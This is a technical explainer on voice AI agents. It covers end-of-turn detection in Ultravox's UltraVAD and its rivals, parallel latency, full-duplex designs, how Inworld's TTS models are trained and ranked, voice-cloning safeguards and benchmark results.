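The length of a silence doesn't show whether a caller has finished speaking. If an agent asks "What's your area code?" and the caller says "408", the answer is complete. If the agent asks for a phone number instead, a caller who says "408" and pauses still has seven digits to give. The two recordings could sound identical, so neither a person nor a detector could reliably tell whether the caller had finished without knowing the question.

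Pauses like this are common on the phone. *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training* (Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 segments of real American call center conversations, which lasted 12 seconds on average and contained about two pauses of 400 milliseconds or more. An agent that replied after 400 milliseconds of silence would often cut in before the caller had finished. A longer wait would prevent some of these interruptions but slow every reply.

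Some detectors use a transcript to predict whether a sentence is complete, so they share the weaknesses of a cascade. Others, such as Pipecat's Smart Turn, process the audio directly. According to Ultravox, these audio detectors used only the caller's latest turn, so they couldn't distinguish the two uses of "408". Ultravox combined the caller's audio with the text of the conversation so far.

### How UltraVAD works

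Ultravox first tried a yes-or-no classifier. The company fine-tuned a language model on examples that each contained the previous turn, the user's latest turn and a label for whether the user had finished. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o supplied the labels. For instance, after a question about the weather, "It was warm today" counted as finished and "It was, um—" as unfinished.

*Context-aware, audio-native endpointing* (Li, 2025) explains why this version struggled. Numbers and lists often look complete in isolation, and the team found it hard to collect enough examples in which the context changed the answer. The labeling model was also unreliable in languages other than English. Some pauses are ambiguous, so forcing each one into "finished" or "unfinished" added noise to the training data.

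The second version uses the probabilities that a language model gives to every possible next token, one of which marks the end of a turn. Ultravox generated artificial conversations, inserted this token wherever a speaker could reasonably stop, and fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the result. The model learned how likely a turn is to end at each point, without needing a label for every pause. To add languages, the company also trained the model on translations of the conversations, and UltraVAD now covers 26 languages. Finally, Ultravox attached its existing projector so that the model could take in audio, and fine-tuned it on artificial dialogues.

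The quantity that UltraVAD calculates is

p = P(end of turn | c, a) = exp(z_end) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

Here c is the text of the conversation so far and a is the audio of the caller's latest turn. After processing both, the model gives each token v in its vocabulary a raw score zᵥ, with z_end for the end-of-turn token. The formula converts z_end into a probability, p. By default, the agent treats the turn as finished if p is above 0.1.

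Ultravox's *Model Card* for UltraVAD recommends starting with a threshold of 0.1 for the probability of the end-of-turn token. A low threshold can work because the model also spreads probability across the words the caller might say next. "It was warm today" could continue with "but", "and" or "until", so the probability of an ending can be modest even at a natural stopping point. The card advises developers to raise the threshold if the agent interrupts too readily and lower it if the agent fails to respond.

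When it was released, UltraVAD couldn't yet use cues such as falling pitch or a drawn-out last word, so the main benefit of taking audio as input was not having to wait for a transcript.

### Ultravox's own test

Ultravox compared UltraVAD with Smart Turn V2 on 400 examples in which the right answer depended on the earlier conversation. It generated the examples artificially, had a general-purpose model label them and then checked the labels by hand. Each detector used its recommended threshold, 0.1 for UltraVAD and 0.5 for Smart Turn V2.

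| Measure | UltraVAD | Smart Turn V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 63.0% |
| Recall: share of finished turns recognized | 97.5% | 79.0% |
| Precision: share of "finished" verdicts that were right | 69.6% | 59.8% |
| Finished turns missed (reconstructed) | 5 of 200 | 42 of 200 |
| Unfinished turns judged finished (reconstructed) | 85 of 200 | 106 of 200 |

Ultravox published only percentages, but the counts can be calculated from them. If F is the number of finished turns, UltraVAD recognized 0.975F of them and missed 0.025F. A precision of 69.6% means it also made about 0.426F false alarms. An accuracy of 77.5% leaves 90 errors in 400 examples, so 0.025F + 0.426F = 90, and F is about 200. Smart Turn V2's percentages also fit 200 finished and 200 unfinished turns.

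UltraVAD's main advantage was therefore that it rarely left a caller waiting after a complete answer. It was much worse at waiting for callers to finish, and would have let the agent interrupt in 85 of the 200 unfinished turns (42.5%). A caller who pauses after the first three digits of a phone number could be interrupted this way. Most pauses on real calls are easier to interpret, so the interruption rate should be lower in ordinary use.

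A higher threshold would prevent some of these interruptions but miss more endings. UltraVAD seems able to use a higher threshold without missing too many. Its area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 89.6%, against 70.0% for Smart Turn V2. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen finished turn scores higher than a randomly chosen unfinished one. Ultravox didn't publish the error counts at other thresholds, so a developer would have to measure them.

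Researchers disagree about which error is worse. Sharon and colleagues treat an early interruption as worse than a modest delay. *A Hierarchical End-of-Turn Model with Primary Speaker Segmentation for Real-Time Conversational AI* (2026) argues that missing the end of a turn does more harm than an occasional false alarm. Ultravox's default fits the second view, though an interruption is probably worse than an extra half second of silence when a caller is reading out a card number.

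The test shows the value of conversation history more than it shows which detector is better overall, because Ultravox chose examples that require the history and Smart Turn V2 had no access to it. On single turns, UltraVAD scored 93.7% and Smart Turn V2 scored 94.3%, almost the same, but these scores are only loosely comparable. Ultravox explained in its original post that it didn't have Smart Turn's test recordings, so it ran UltraVAD on Smart Turn's training recordings and compared the result with the score Pipecat had reported on the test set. Li presented both figures as test set scores in a later post.

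### Running the models in parallel

An endpointing model can slow an agent down if everything else has to wait for its result. Ultravox avoids this by starting the reply before that result arrives. Once the VAD model has detected enough silence, UltraVAD estimates whether the caller has finished while the main Ultravox model begins a reply and sends it to text-to-speech. If UltraVAD predicts that the caller hasn't finished, the platform can discard the reply.

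Let s be the silence before the two jobs start, e the time UltraVAD needs, and r the time until the main model and text-to-speech produce their first audio. If the jobs ran one after the other, the caller would wait

T = s + e + r

When they run in parallel, the wait is

T = s + max(e, r)

Ultravox puts r at around 500 milliseconds. UltraVAD takes 65 to 110 milliseconds on an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor. For s, Ultravox's documentation gives a default wait of 384 milliseconds, or twelve slices of audio. If both jobs start at the end of that wait and UltraVAD takes 110 milliseconds, the results are

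- one after the other: 384 + 110 + 500 = 994 milliseconds
- in parallel: 384 + max(110, 500) = 884 milliseconds

The parallel figure is close to the median of 864 milliseconds that Ultravox quoted from a benchmark by the Pipecat team. However, the jobs may start before the 384 milliseconds are up. Ultravox describes that time as the minimum wait before a response, and wrote elsewhere that UltraVAD runs after "a few chunks of silence". If the jobs started after three slices, or 96 milliseconds, the total would be 596 milliseconds.

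Endpointing adds no delay as long as e is smaller than r. With these figures, UltraVAD has almost 400 milliseconds to spare, and Li wrote that this was why the team chose a large model over a smaller, less accurate one. Smart Turn v3, the successor to the version that Ultravox tested, has 8 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as UltraVAD's backbone.

Running the models in parallel also wastes some computation. A call center turn with two long pauses could trigger three replies, and the caller would hear only the last. Running in parallel doesn't shorten the initial silence either. Ultravox calls that wait the safest VAD setting for developers to change, but warns that shortening it makes the agent more likely to interrupt people mid-thought.

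### Independent tests of endpointing

Jiang and colleagues tested 14 turn-taking systems on their recordings, but not UltraVAD. The table shows the results for six. A false alarm means the system mistook a pause within a turn for the end of the turn.

| System | Basis for the decision | Endings detected | False alarms | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Server VAD | Length of silence | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
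| OpenAI Semantic VAD | Silence and whether the speaker seems finished | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| Smart Turn v3 | Audio of the turn | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1,017 ms |
| VAP | Prediction of who will speak next | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | Full-duplex model | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |
| Moshi | Full-duplex model | 23.3% | 4.4% | 702 ms |

The two OpenAI modes show the trade-off most clearly, because they differ only in how they detect the end of a turn. Server VAD measures silence. It caught nearly every ending but mistook half of the pauses for endings. Semantic VAD adds a classifier and, according to OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, waits longer when the classifier indicates that the user probably has more to say. It almost never cut in early but missed more than two thirds of the endings.

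VAP (voice activity projection) had the best balance, but the researchers had fine-tuned it on conversations collected for the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage over commercial systems. UltraVAD's 42.5% false alarm rate isn't comparable with the rates in this table because Ultravox's examples were deliberately ambiguous, while Jiang and colleagues included ordinary pauses.

Rankings also depend on the test. In May 2026, *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported that OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 led with 96.1% on Conversational Dynamics, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. That score averages several skills, including turn-taking, pauses and interruptions, so it doesn't show how often an agent would cut off a caller.

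Sharon and colleagues trained the same small detector twice, once on 10,000 segments of call center conversation and once on 10,000 single utterances that were either spoken to machines or synthesized. On other customer service calls, the detector trained on conversation signaled the end of a turn too early in 19.1% of turns, compared with 71.5% for the other one. This supports Ultravox's decision to train on whole conversations. But UltraVAD's training conversations were artificial, and synthetic speech may lack some of the hesitations that help a detector recognize an unfinished turn. The result also makes UltraVAD's near tie on single turns less informative about how it performs on phone calls.

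A Turkish experiment suggests that the time saved may be small. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) tested a language model that, like UltraVAD, estimates the probability that a turn is over, but reads only text. In a simulation, adding this estimate to a silence rule shortened the delay by about 0.09 seconds at the same rate of interruptions. The speaker's timing also helped, and on held-out recordings, combining timing with the language model outperformed the other systems that used timing. An agent with VAD already has the timing information, so using it requires almost nothing extra.

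### What Inworld used before the purchase

Before the purchase, Inworld's own platform used a detector from the Smart Turn family, which Ultravox had chosen as its rival. In April 2026, Gibbs (2026) wrote in *What Is Semantic VAD?* that Inworld's Realtime API combined a Smart Turn detector with Silero VAD, a widely used speech detector. After the purchase, Inworld's *Configuring models* still listed this combination as an option, but the default was a mode based on Inworld's own speech recognition model.

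The default mode uses two silence limits and a confidence score. Developers choose among three presets:

| Eagerness | First check after | Confidence needed | Turn ends regardless after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 750 ms | 0.90 | 2,000 ms |
| Medium | 400 ms | 0.75 | 1,000 ms |
| High | 160 ms | 0.65 | 800 ms |

Suppose a caller says "408" and pauses for 1.2 seconds to find the rest of the number. On the medium setting, the software checks after 400 milliseconds whether the caller has finished. Even if it correctly detects that the caller hasn't, it ends the turn after one second of silence. On the low setting, the caller would have two seconds, unless the model became wrongly confident that the turn was over.

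The upper limit keeps the caller from waiting indefinitely when the agent misses the end of a turn, but the agent can still interrupt anyone who pauses long enough, as it would with silence-only detection. Gibbs recommended the low setting for companions and language tutors, whose users often stop to think, and the high setting for bookings and simple lookups.

Inworld's speech recognition service also measures silence in coarse steps, which Inworld's *Turn detection* gives as 96 milliseconds each. A limit of 300 milliseconds therefore takes effect only after 384 milliseconds, at the end of the fourth step.

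### Interruptions and other voices

While the agent is speaking, the software has to decide whether a sound from the caller should stop the agent. The agent should stop for "no, wait" but not for a backchannel such as "uh-huh". By default, 90 milliseconds of speech is enough to interrupt the agent on Ultravox's platform, and most backchannels last longer than that. Ultravox says it sets voice detection to trigger aggressively because callers expect quick reactions, and that other models then correct the false alarms. It gives no error rates for those corrections. When it released UltraVAD, the company still listed interruptions, backchannels and group conversations as future work.

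Distinguishing an interruption from a backchannel, such as "uh-huh", takes time because the two can sound the same at first. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI's Server VAD caught 99% of interruptions, with a median delay of 184 milliseconds, but it also reacted to nearly half of the backchannels. The recordings contained about seven backchannels for every interruption. At those rates, an agent would stop unnecessarily about three times for every time it stopped correctly. People may use backchannels less often with a machine, which would make unnecessary stops less common.

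VAP detected 94.5% of interruptions, with a false alarm rate of 10.7%, but took about a second to react. That may be fast enough, because the people in the recordings kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds after being interrupted.

Researchers have done less testing on conversations with several speakers. Jiang and colleagues recorded only pairs, with each person in a separate booth. A phone may also pick up a television or someone else in the room. *A Hierarchical End-of-Turn Model* addresses part of this problem by identifying both the main speaker and the end of the turn. It also detects backchannels so that an agent can ignore them, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 70.6%.

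### Full-duplex systems and GPT-Live

A full-duplex system listens and speaks at the same time, so it doesn't need a separate model to determine when to speak. OpenAI launched one, GPT-Live, in ChatGPT in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced a version for developers of voice agents.

*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains why OpenAI removed the turn detector. In its earlier systems, a small detector estimated when the user had finished, and the much larger language model could start only after that. Ultravox's parallel method avoids part of that delay but still requires a silence before any work begins. GPT-Live's voice model receives audio continuously and can speak, wait or say "mhmm" at any point. It passes requests that need more reasoning or an outside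 tool to a second model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and can keep talking in the meantime.

In the shop example, the voice model could tell the caller it was checking while GPT-5.5 looked up order 4172. The voice model listens even while it speaks, so it could hear the caller say "Sorry, 4173". OpenAI starts the second model at the beginning of the conversation and has it process the initial context in advance, which shortens the first lookup.

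The best argument for a full-duplex design is that people's speech overlaps in conversation. An agent that always waits for 384 milliseconds of silence can't start 151 milliseconds before the end of a turn, however accurate its endpointing model is. A turn-based agent can imitate some full-duplex behavior. Inworld's *Back-channel responses* describes an optional feature in which a small language model checks every 800 milliseconds whether to say something like "uh-huh" while the user is talking. By default, the agent makes at most three of these responses per turn, at least four seconds apart. Its main reply still waits for the turn to end.

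Full-duplex operation is harder to run because each conversation sends audio to the model throughout, and late audio can cause an audible gap. OpenAI therefore had to plan its capacity around how many conversations it could keep on schedule at once. Long conversations also exceed the model's context limit, so OpenAI prepares a second copy of the model with a shortened history while the first continues the conversation, then switches to it.

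OpenAI still needs to divide conversations into turns, because ChatGPT's written display and parts of its safety and analytics systems work with separate messages. Other software reconstructs these messages from the overlapping speech. This is easier than live endpointing because the software can correct a boundary using the speech that follows it.

The main advantage of Ultravox's design is control. A developer can adjust one threshold, test its effect on recorded calls and replace the main language model without retraining the endpointing model. The large model also needs to run only around pauses, not throughout the call. For a business whose callers mainly read out numbers and answer questions, these advantages may matter more than natural overlap in speech.

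The two full-duplex models that Jiang and colleagues tested did not outperform the best separate detector. Gemini 3.1 Live responded to 65.7% of turn endings and Moshi to 23.3%, partly because Moshi gradually fell silent during long sessions. However, the test put both models at a disadvantage. The researchers played each model one side of a recorded conversation, so the speaker never reacted to what the model said. The models' delays also included the time to generate a reply, while the detectors' delays did not. The test did not include GPT-Live, which was not yet available when the researchers ran Gemini in June 2026. Uberti and Malkani did not report how often GPT-Live interrupts people or misses the end of a turn.

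## How Inworld's models produce speech

Text-to-speech turns a voice agent's written reply into sound. The survey *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) explains that in older systems, one neural network predicted a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's strength at each frequency over time, and another converted the chart into audio. In Inworld's TTS-1, from mid-2025, a language model generates the speech one small piece at a time, much as a chatbot generates text.

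Inworld's *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) is the company's most detailed account of how its voices work. Newer models have replaced TTS-1, so the report's measurements don't apply to the voices customers hear today.

### From text to sound

A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so it needs tokens that represent sound before it can produce speech. Inworld trained a codec, in which an encoder turns audio into tokens and a decoder turns tokens back into audio. The codec has 65,536 different tokens and represents each second of speech with 50 tokens. Inworld added these tokens to the vocabularies of two Llama models, a small one for TTS-1 and Llama 3.1 8B for TTS-1-Max. Ultravox has also used Llama 3.1 8B as a backbone.

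Suppose the shop's agent has to say "It left our warehouse this morning and should reach you by six", which takes about four seconds. The shop has supplied a ten-second recording of the voice it wants.

1. The encoder turns the recording into 500 tokens.
2. Software builds a prompt from those tokens, a transcript of the recording and the new sentence.
3. The language model predicts the next audio token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this about 200 times, until it predicts a marker that ends the speech.
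4. The decoder expands each second's 50 tokens into 300 frames, and each frame produces 160 measurements of the sound wave. That makes 50 × 6 × 160 = 48,000 measurements per second.

The sample determines the voice because the model has learned that a recording usually continues with the same speaker. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) described this way of copying a voice more than two years before TTS-1. Developers still use the codec design that Inworld adapted, for example in the newer speech model described in the *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026).

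With streaming, the decoder starts once it has a small batch of tokens, so the caller doesn't have to wait for all 200. The language model generates the rest while the first words play. It has to produce at least 50 tokens per second for every caller, or the agent will pause in the middle of a sentence.

Joining two batches in the middle of a word can cause an audible click, so Inworld's software looks for the last short silence in each batch and plays the audio only up to that point. For example, if a batch ends halfway through "warehouse", the caller hears "It left our", and the decoder processes the tokens for "warehouse" again with the next batch. Short batches also tended to vary in volume. Inworld reduced this by giving the decoder some earlier tokens as context and then discarding the audio already played.

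### How Inworld trained TTS-1

Inworld first trained the models on about a million hours of audio, mostly without transcripts, to predict the next audio token. About a tenth of the data was ordinary text, which kept the models from losing their understanding of language.

Next came about 200,000 hours of speech with transcripts. Inworld had discarded the fifth of the recordings with the lowest sound quality, and then the fastest and slowest 5% of the speech. In this stage, training reduces

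L = −Σₛ log P(yₛ | x, y₁, …, yₛ₋₁)

where x is the text and yₛ is the audio token at position s in the real recording. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the sounds that the speaker actually made.

Imitating recordings doesn't directly penalize a model for skipping a word or inserting a click, so Inworld added reinforcement learning. The model read each text aloud eight times, and software gave every reading a score:

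R = exp(−2.5 × WER) + similarity + quality

WER, the word error rate, is the number of word errors in Whisper's transcript of the reading divided by the number of words in the text. The other two terms measure how closely the voice resembles the sample and how clean the audio sounds, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A reading with no wrong words gets 1 point for accuracy, and one with a fifth of its words wrong gets about 0.61. Training then raises the probability of readings that score above the average of their group of eight and lowers the probability of the others.

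In Inworld's English tests, this stage cut the error rate of TTS-1 from 7.9% to 6.3% and that of TTS-1-Max from 6.9% to 5.1%. The gains are probably real but may be somewhat overstated, because the tests used the same kind of measure that the training had rewarded. TTS-1-Max did worst on very short texts, averaging seven characters, with an error rate of 8.2%. Some of those errors may be Whisper's transcription mistakes, since such short clips give it little context.

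Inworld also had about 20 people compare its voices with those of three competitors in a blind test. They preferred TTS-1-Max to a model from ElevenLabs in 26 of 44 comparisons, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

### From TTS-1 to TTS-2

| Model | Released | Main changes according to Inworld |
|---|---|---|
| TTS-1 and TTS-1-Max | June 2025 | 11 languages, fixed list of speaking styles |
| TTS-1.5 Mini and Max | January 2026 | 15 languages, about four times faster to start speaking |
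| Realtime TTS-2 | Preview in May 2026, general release around early September | Plain-language directions, audio of earlier turns, one voice across languages |
| Realtime TTS-2 Flash | August 2026 | Faster and cheaper, without plain-language directions |

According to Inworld's *TTS release notes*, TTS-1.5 makes 40% fewer word errors and is 30% more expressive than earlier models, but the notes don't explain how the company measured expressiveness. Microsoft Azure's catalog page for the smaller version, *Inworld TTS 1.5 Mini*, describes a speech language model with an audio codec, so the basic method seems to have carried over from TTS-1. Inworld has described TTS-2's inputs and outputs, but its launch material doesn't explain the network between them.

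TTS-1 accepted written directions for eight speaking styles, such as "angry" and "whispering", and seven sounds, such as a sigh. When Inworld put a style label in front of each training example, the labels had no effect, possibly because the codec mixes a speaker's identity and manner in the same tokens. The labels worked after Inworld joined neutral and emotional recordings of the same person, with the label between them, so that the model could learn what changed and what stayed the same.

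TTS-2 accepts free-form descriptions of how to speak, written in square brackets. Inworld's launch page, *Realtime TTS-2* (2026), gives the example "speak sadly, as if something bad just happened", and Inworld says such long descriptions work better than single words. At first, the effect of these directions could wear off partway through a longer text. Since August, each direction has lasted until the text contains another one or a reset tag.

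A language model can write these directions itself. In the shop example, it could put "calm and apologetic" before its answer to the irritated caller. Ultravox's model could therefore influence the agent's voice through the text it already produces, if it had detected the irritation.

TTS-2 also takes in the audio of the conversation so far. According to Inworld, the model says "Okay, so what do you want to do next?" more brightly after a joke and more softly after bad news, with no instruction from the developer. Inworld's chief science officer, Igor Poletaev, said in the launch announcement that the company had trained the model on audio from whole exchanges. The evidence on the launch page is two sample recordings, which show that the effect is possible but not how often it occurs or how often the model uses the wrong tone.

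TTS-2 probably needed more than a small change to the TTS-1 design. Inworld trained TTS-1 on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, or about 41 seconds of audio. A two-minute call would take 6,000 tokens at the same rate. TTS-2 must therefore use longer sequences, a more compact representation of the audio, or only part of the conversation.

This feature could address the weakness that Billa found in Ultravox, whose answers made little use of a caller's tone. But TTS-2 can change only how a reply sounds, so if an angry caller needs a different answer, the language model has to detect the anger. Inworld describes the feature as automatic inside sessions of its Realtime API, so the Ultravox agents that it moved to TTS-2 in September may have gained the new voice without the feature.

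**One voice in many languages.** Inworld says a TTS-2 voice keeps its identity in more than 100 languages, even when the language changes mid-sentence. Cloudflare, which offers the model to its own customers, lists 15 of the languages as ready for production and more than 90 as experimental. Inworld says on its launch page that developers don't need to specify the language, but in its release notes it recommends doing so for the best results. The notes also describe a separate "localization" step for voices that should sound native, which suggests that keeping the same voice doesn't guarantee a good accent.

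### What listening arenas measure

Inworld's main evidence that its voices sound good is its position in a listening arena, where people compare voices without knowing which company made them. Artificial Analysis runs the best-known arena, in which listeners hear two recordings of the same text and must pick one. According to the firm's *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, most of the published ratings come from a paid panel, and for English the firm selects native speakers who live in the United States or Britain.

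A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into scores. On the usual Elo scale, which also ranks chess players, the chance that listeners prefer voice A to voice B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance.

On 2 August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* ranked the preview of TTS-2 ninth with 1,189 points, while Simba 3.2 was first with 1,229. By the rating formula, listeners would choose TTS-2 over Simba 3.2 in about 44% of comparisons. TTS-2's score had a margin of error of 14 points either way, and its true rank could have been from fifth to ninth.

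Inworld had held first place several times before that. Modular (2025), which helped Inworld speed up its models, reported that TTS-1-Max was first in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis ranked TTS-1.5 Max first in early June 2026. Another copy of the ranking from that month listed TTS-2 third. The models' scores fell only slightly by August, but several strong competitors had joined the list.

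The August ranking is also out of date, because it predates the general release of TTS-2 and the two speech models that Google launched in late September. ElevenLabs's Eleven v4, which was not on the August list, leads Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* with 1,341 points. Scores can shift as models join and votes accumulate, so comparing that score with TTS-2's from August gives only a rough idea of the gap.

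In August, TTS-2 scored seven points below TTS-1.5 Max, the model it was meant to improve on. The difference is well within the margin of error, but still surprising for a model that Inworld calls its most expressive. The arena's design may explain it. Every model reads an isolated text, so TTS-2 has no earlier turns to respond to, and the comparison doesn't test how well a model follows directions. Listeners also judge the voice without having talked to it.

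The arena leaves out other things that matter on a phone call:

- **Speed.** Listeners hear finished recordings, so a slow model loses no votes. Artificial Analysis measures delay separately.
- **Reliability.** The firm generates each sample once and reuses it. A model that garbles one reply in a hundred could easily escape notice.
- **Length.** Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena* lets people vote after three seconds of each recording, which is too short to reveal a voice that drifts or becomes tiring.
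- **Exact details.** Some texts contain codes and numbers, but a listener may still prefer a pleasant voice that gets a digit wrong. A separate test covers pronunciation.

In the main ranking, each company's model speaks with the company's own voices, so a model may also score higher because people like its voice. Artificial Analysis runs another arena in which every model copies the same eight professionally recorded English voices. This makes the comparison fairer, but these recordings are better than what many customers will upload.

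Phone lines remove much of the detail that makes a voice sound rich. Vapi's *Inworld TTS-2* (2026) ranks the model eighth in a blind comparison of cloned voices at phone quality, as of mid-June. With only 30 votes, its likely rank was anywhere from 4th to 18th. Vapi sells a platform for voice agents, so it isn't a neutral judge.

No single ranking is likely to identify the best voice. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* presents a benchmark with eight groups of abilities, and no text-to-speech system ranked in the top five in all eight. A shop that reads out order numbers and a companion app that needs a warm voice could reasonably choose different models.

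### The Realtime API

An app that uses Inworld's Realtime API specifies which components to use and sends the caller's audio. In Inworld's example, the app uses Inworld's speech recognition, a Claude model from Anthropic and TTS-2. An app can also let Inworld's router select from more than 200 language models.

The speech recognition model can produce a "voice profile" along with the transcript, estimating the caller's age, accent, emotional tone and pace. In the shop example, the language model could receive the words "Where is my order?" with a note that the caller sounds frustrated. The system would still be a cascade, but it would keep some information about the caller's tone. How much this helps depends on how accurate the labels are, and the launch page gives no figures for that.

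Inworld's launch page says the company "built each layer ourselves", but the language models come from other companies. The default setup was more modest than the one on the launch page. As of July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* listed it as Inworld's speech recognition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and TTS-1.5 Mini, so developers who kept the defaults didn't get the features of TTS-2.

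### Where Ultravox's models could fit

Inworld didn't specify in its announcement which parts of the Realtime API it would replace with Ultravox's technology, so the table is an inference from how the products work.

| Step | Inworld's current part | Possible replacement from Ultravox | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of a turn | A mode based on its speech recognition | UltraVAD | A much larger model to run |
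| Understanding the caller | Speech recognition and voice profile | Ultravox's speech language model | No transcript or profile |
| Writing the reply | A language model chosen by the developer or router | The same Ultravox model | Far fewer language models to choose from |
| Speaking | TTS-2 or another Inworld voice | None | |

UltraVAD looks like the easiest part to add, because it doesn't affect which language model writes the reply. It uses conversation history, which would help Inworld's agents wait for the rest of a phone number after "408". Inworld would first need to address UltraVAD's high rate of false alarms on ambiguous pauses.

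Replacing speech recognition and the language model with Ultravox's model would remove a step before the reply. But Inworld would lose the router's choice of language models, because each Ultravox projector works with only one backbone. Inworld could instead offer Ultravox as an option in the router and run speech recognition in parallel for apps that need a transcript. Callers wouldn't have to wait for the transcript, but this setup would require more computation.

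A single model that both understands and produces speech would be a bigger step. Inworld's models already generate audio tokens, which Ultravox had planned for its own models to do, but combining the two companies' models would be difficult. When Inworld mixed text instructions into the second stage of training for TTS-1, the model often failed to produce speech reliably. Ultravox avoids a similar problem by leaving its backbone unchanged, but that might not be possible in a model that also has to produce speech. In the near term, Inworld seems more likely to use two models, with Ultravox generating text and TTS-2 converting it to speech.

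### Cloning a voice

Inworld offers two ways to copy a voice. Instant cloning puts a recording in the prompt, as in the shop example, and doesn't change the model. For TTS-2, Inworld asks for 5 to 15 seconds of clean speech from one person. Professional cloning uses more recordings to train a small set of additional parameters for that speaker, which brings the copy closer to the original.

A short sample contains the speaker's mood as well as their voice, and the model can't fully separate the two. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* warns that emotion can carry over from the sample into new speech. An agent whose voice was cloned from a cheerful recording might sound cheerful while telling a caller that a package is lost. Speech quality can also deteriorate in long passages generated from a short sample. Settings that keep the voice closer to the original tend to make it less expressive.

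Background noise, errors in the text, long passages and changes of language can also weaken a voice clone, according to *RVCBench*, a test of cloning systems. Cloning a synthetic voice makes the result worse too, so Inworld advises customers who switch from another supplier to upload the original recording instead of that supplier's synthetic version.

The same technology can imitate someone who never agreed to it. The TTS-1 report says Inworld guarded against this by keeping the trained models private, putting an inaudible watermark in all audio from its production service, and requiring people who cloned a voice on its website to confirm that they had the rights to it. Azure's page for TTS-1.5 Mini says customers should not use the model to impersonate real people without their consent.

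These rules rely heavily on the customer's honesty. The report mentions a confirmation by the person uploading the recording, but no check with the person who speaks in it. In Inworld's example of cloning a voice through its API, the developer sends only a name, a language and the audio, although Inworld's terms may impose further conditions. The watermark can help investigators identify synthetic speech afterward, but someone who answers a call from a cloned voice can't hear the watermark.

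Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* that Google similarly requires developers to get the speaker's consent before they clone a voice from a 30-second sample. Google also watermarks the audio and attaches a record of when the file was made and whether anyone has changed it since.

Many businesses don't need to copy a real person's voice. TTS-2 can create a new voice from a written description, such as a woman in her late thirties with a warm, low voice and a slight rasp. This avoids having to ask a speaker for permission, though the result could still resemble a real person's voice.

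## Accuracy, speed and price compared with rivals

When Ultravox released v0.7 in December 2025, it advertised the model as the world's smartest of its kind. It based this claim mainly on two tests, one of reasoning about spoken questions and one of tool use in long conversations. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis added a ranking based on a test in which people talk to two unnamed agents and choose the one they prefer. The ranking includes Inworld's voice agent service but not Ultravox.

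### Reasoning about spoken questions

Big Bench Audio contains 1,000 questions read by 23 synthetic voices. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes four equal groups of questions, in which a model must judge whether an argument is valid, work out whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, count objects, or determine whether someone is telling the truth. Another AI model compares each answer with the official one.

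*Why speech-to-speech is the future for AI voice agents* (Koch, 2026) gives an example from the last group. Osvaldo lies, Phoebe says that Osvaldo lies, and three more people each say whether the person before them tells the truth. The model has to say whether the last person, Delbert, tells the truth, and the correct answer is no. Three of the four groups have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 37.5%.

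Ultravox reported a score of 91.8% for v0.7, or 97% when the model reasoned at length before answering. In February 2026, Koch called 91.8% the highest score of any speech model then available, but Aigazine had already reported 92.3% for xAI's Grok Voice Agent. Ultravox's 97% was higher than Grok's score, but callers would have to wait for the extended reasoning.

Koch acknowledged that the test is narrow. Each question stands alone, and a model doesn't have to use tools, cope with noise or handle interruptions. All of these abilities matter more than solving logic puzzles when a caller asks about an order.

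### Tool use over thirty turns

Daily, the company behind Pipecat, built a test that is closer to a voice agent's work. Its *Benchmarking LLMs for Voice Agent Use Cases* describes a scripted conversation of 30 user turns. The agent receives instructions, background information about an event and about half a dozen tools, including one for recording a user's dietary needs. Daily ran the conversation ten times per model, or 300 turns each.

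Claude Opus 4.5 judged each turn on three points:

- **Tool use:** whether the agent called the right tool with the right details, or correctly called none.
- **Instruction following:** whether it answered the question or moved the task forward.
- **Factual grounding:** whether it avoided contradicting the background information.

For example, an agent fails on instruction following if it asks for a name the user has already given. For models that take speech as input, Daily also counted the turns in which the model gave a usable response.

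The results below come from the benchmark's code repository, *Multi-Turn Eval*, by Daily's Kwindla Kramer (username kwindla). The columns from tool use to usable responses show the number of successes out of 300.

| System | Overall | Tool use | Instructions | Facts | Usable responses | Median delay, no tool | Mean delay, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox v0.7 | 97.7% | 293 | 294 | 298 | 300 | 0.864 s | 2.406 s |
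| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 93.3% | 282 | 280 | 300 | 299 | 1.152 s | 2.251 s |
| GPT Realtime | 86.7% | 271 | 260 | 300 | 296 | 1.536 s | 2.199 s |
| Gemini Live | 86.0% | 258 | 261 | 293 | 278 | 2.624 s | 4.082 s |

Ultravox published most of these figures in January 2026. The repository later added GPT-Realtime-1.5, which narrowed Ultravox's lead from 11 percentage points to 4.4.

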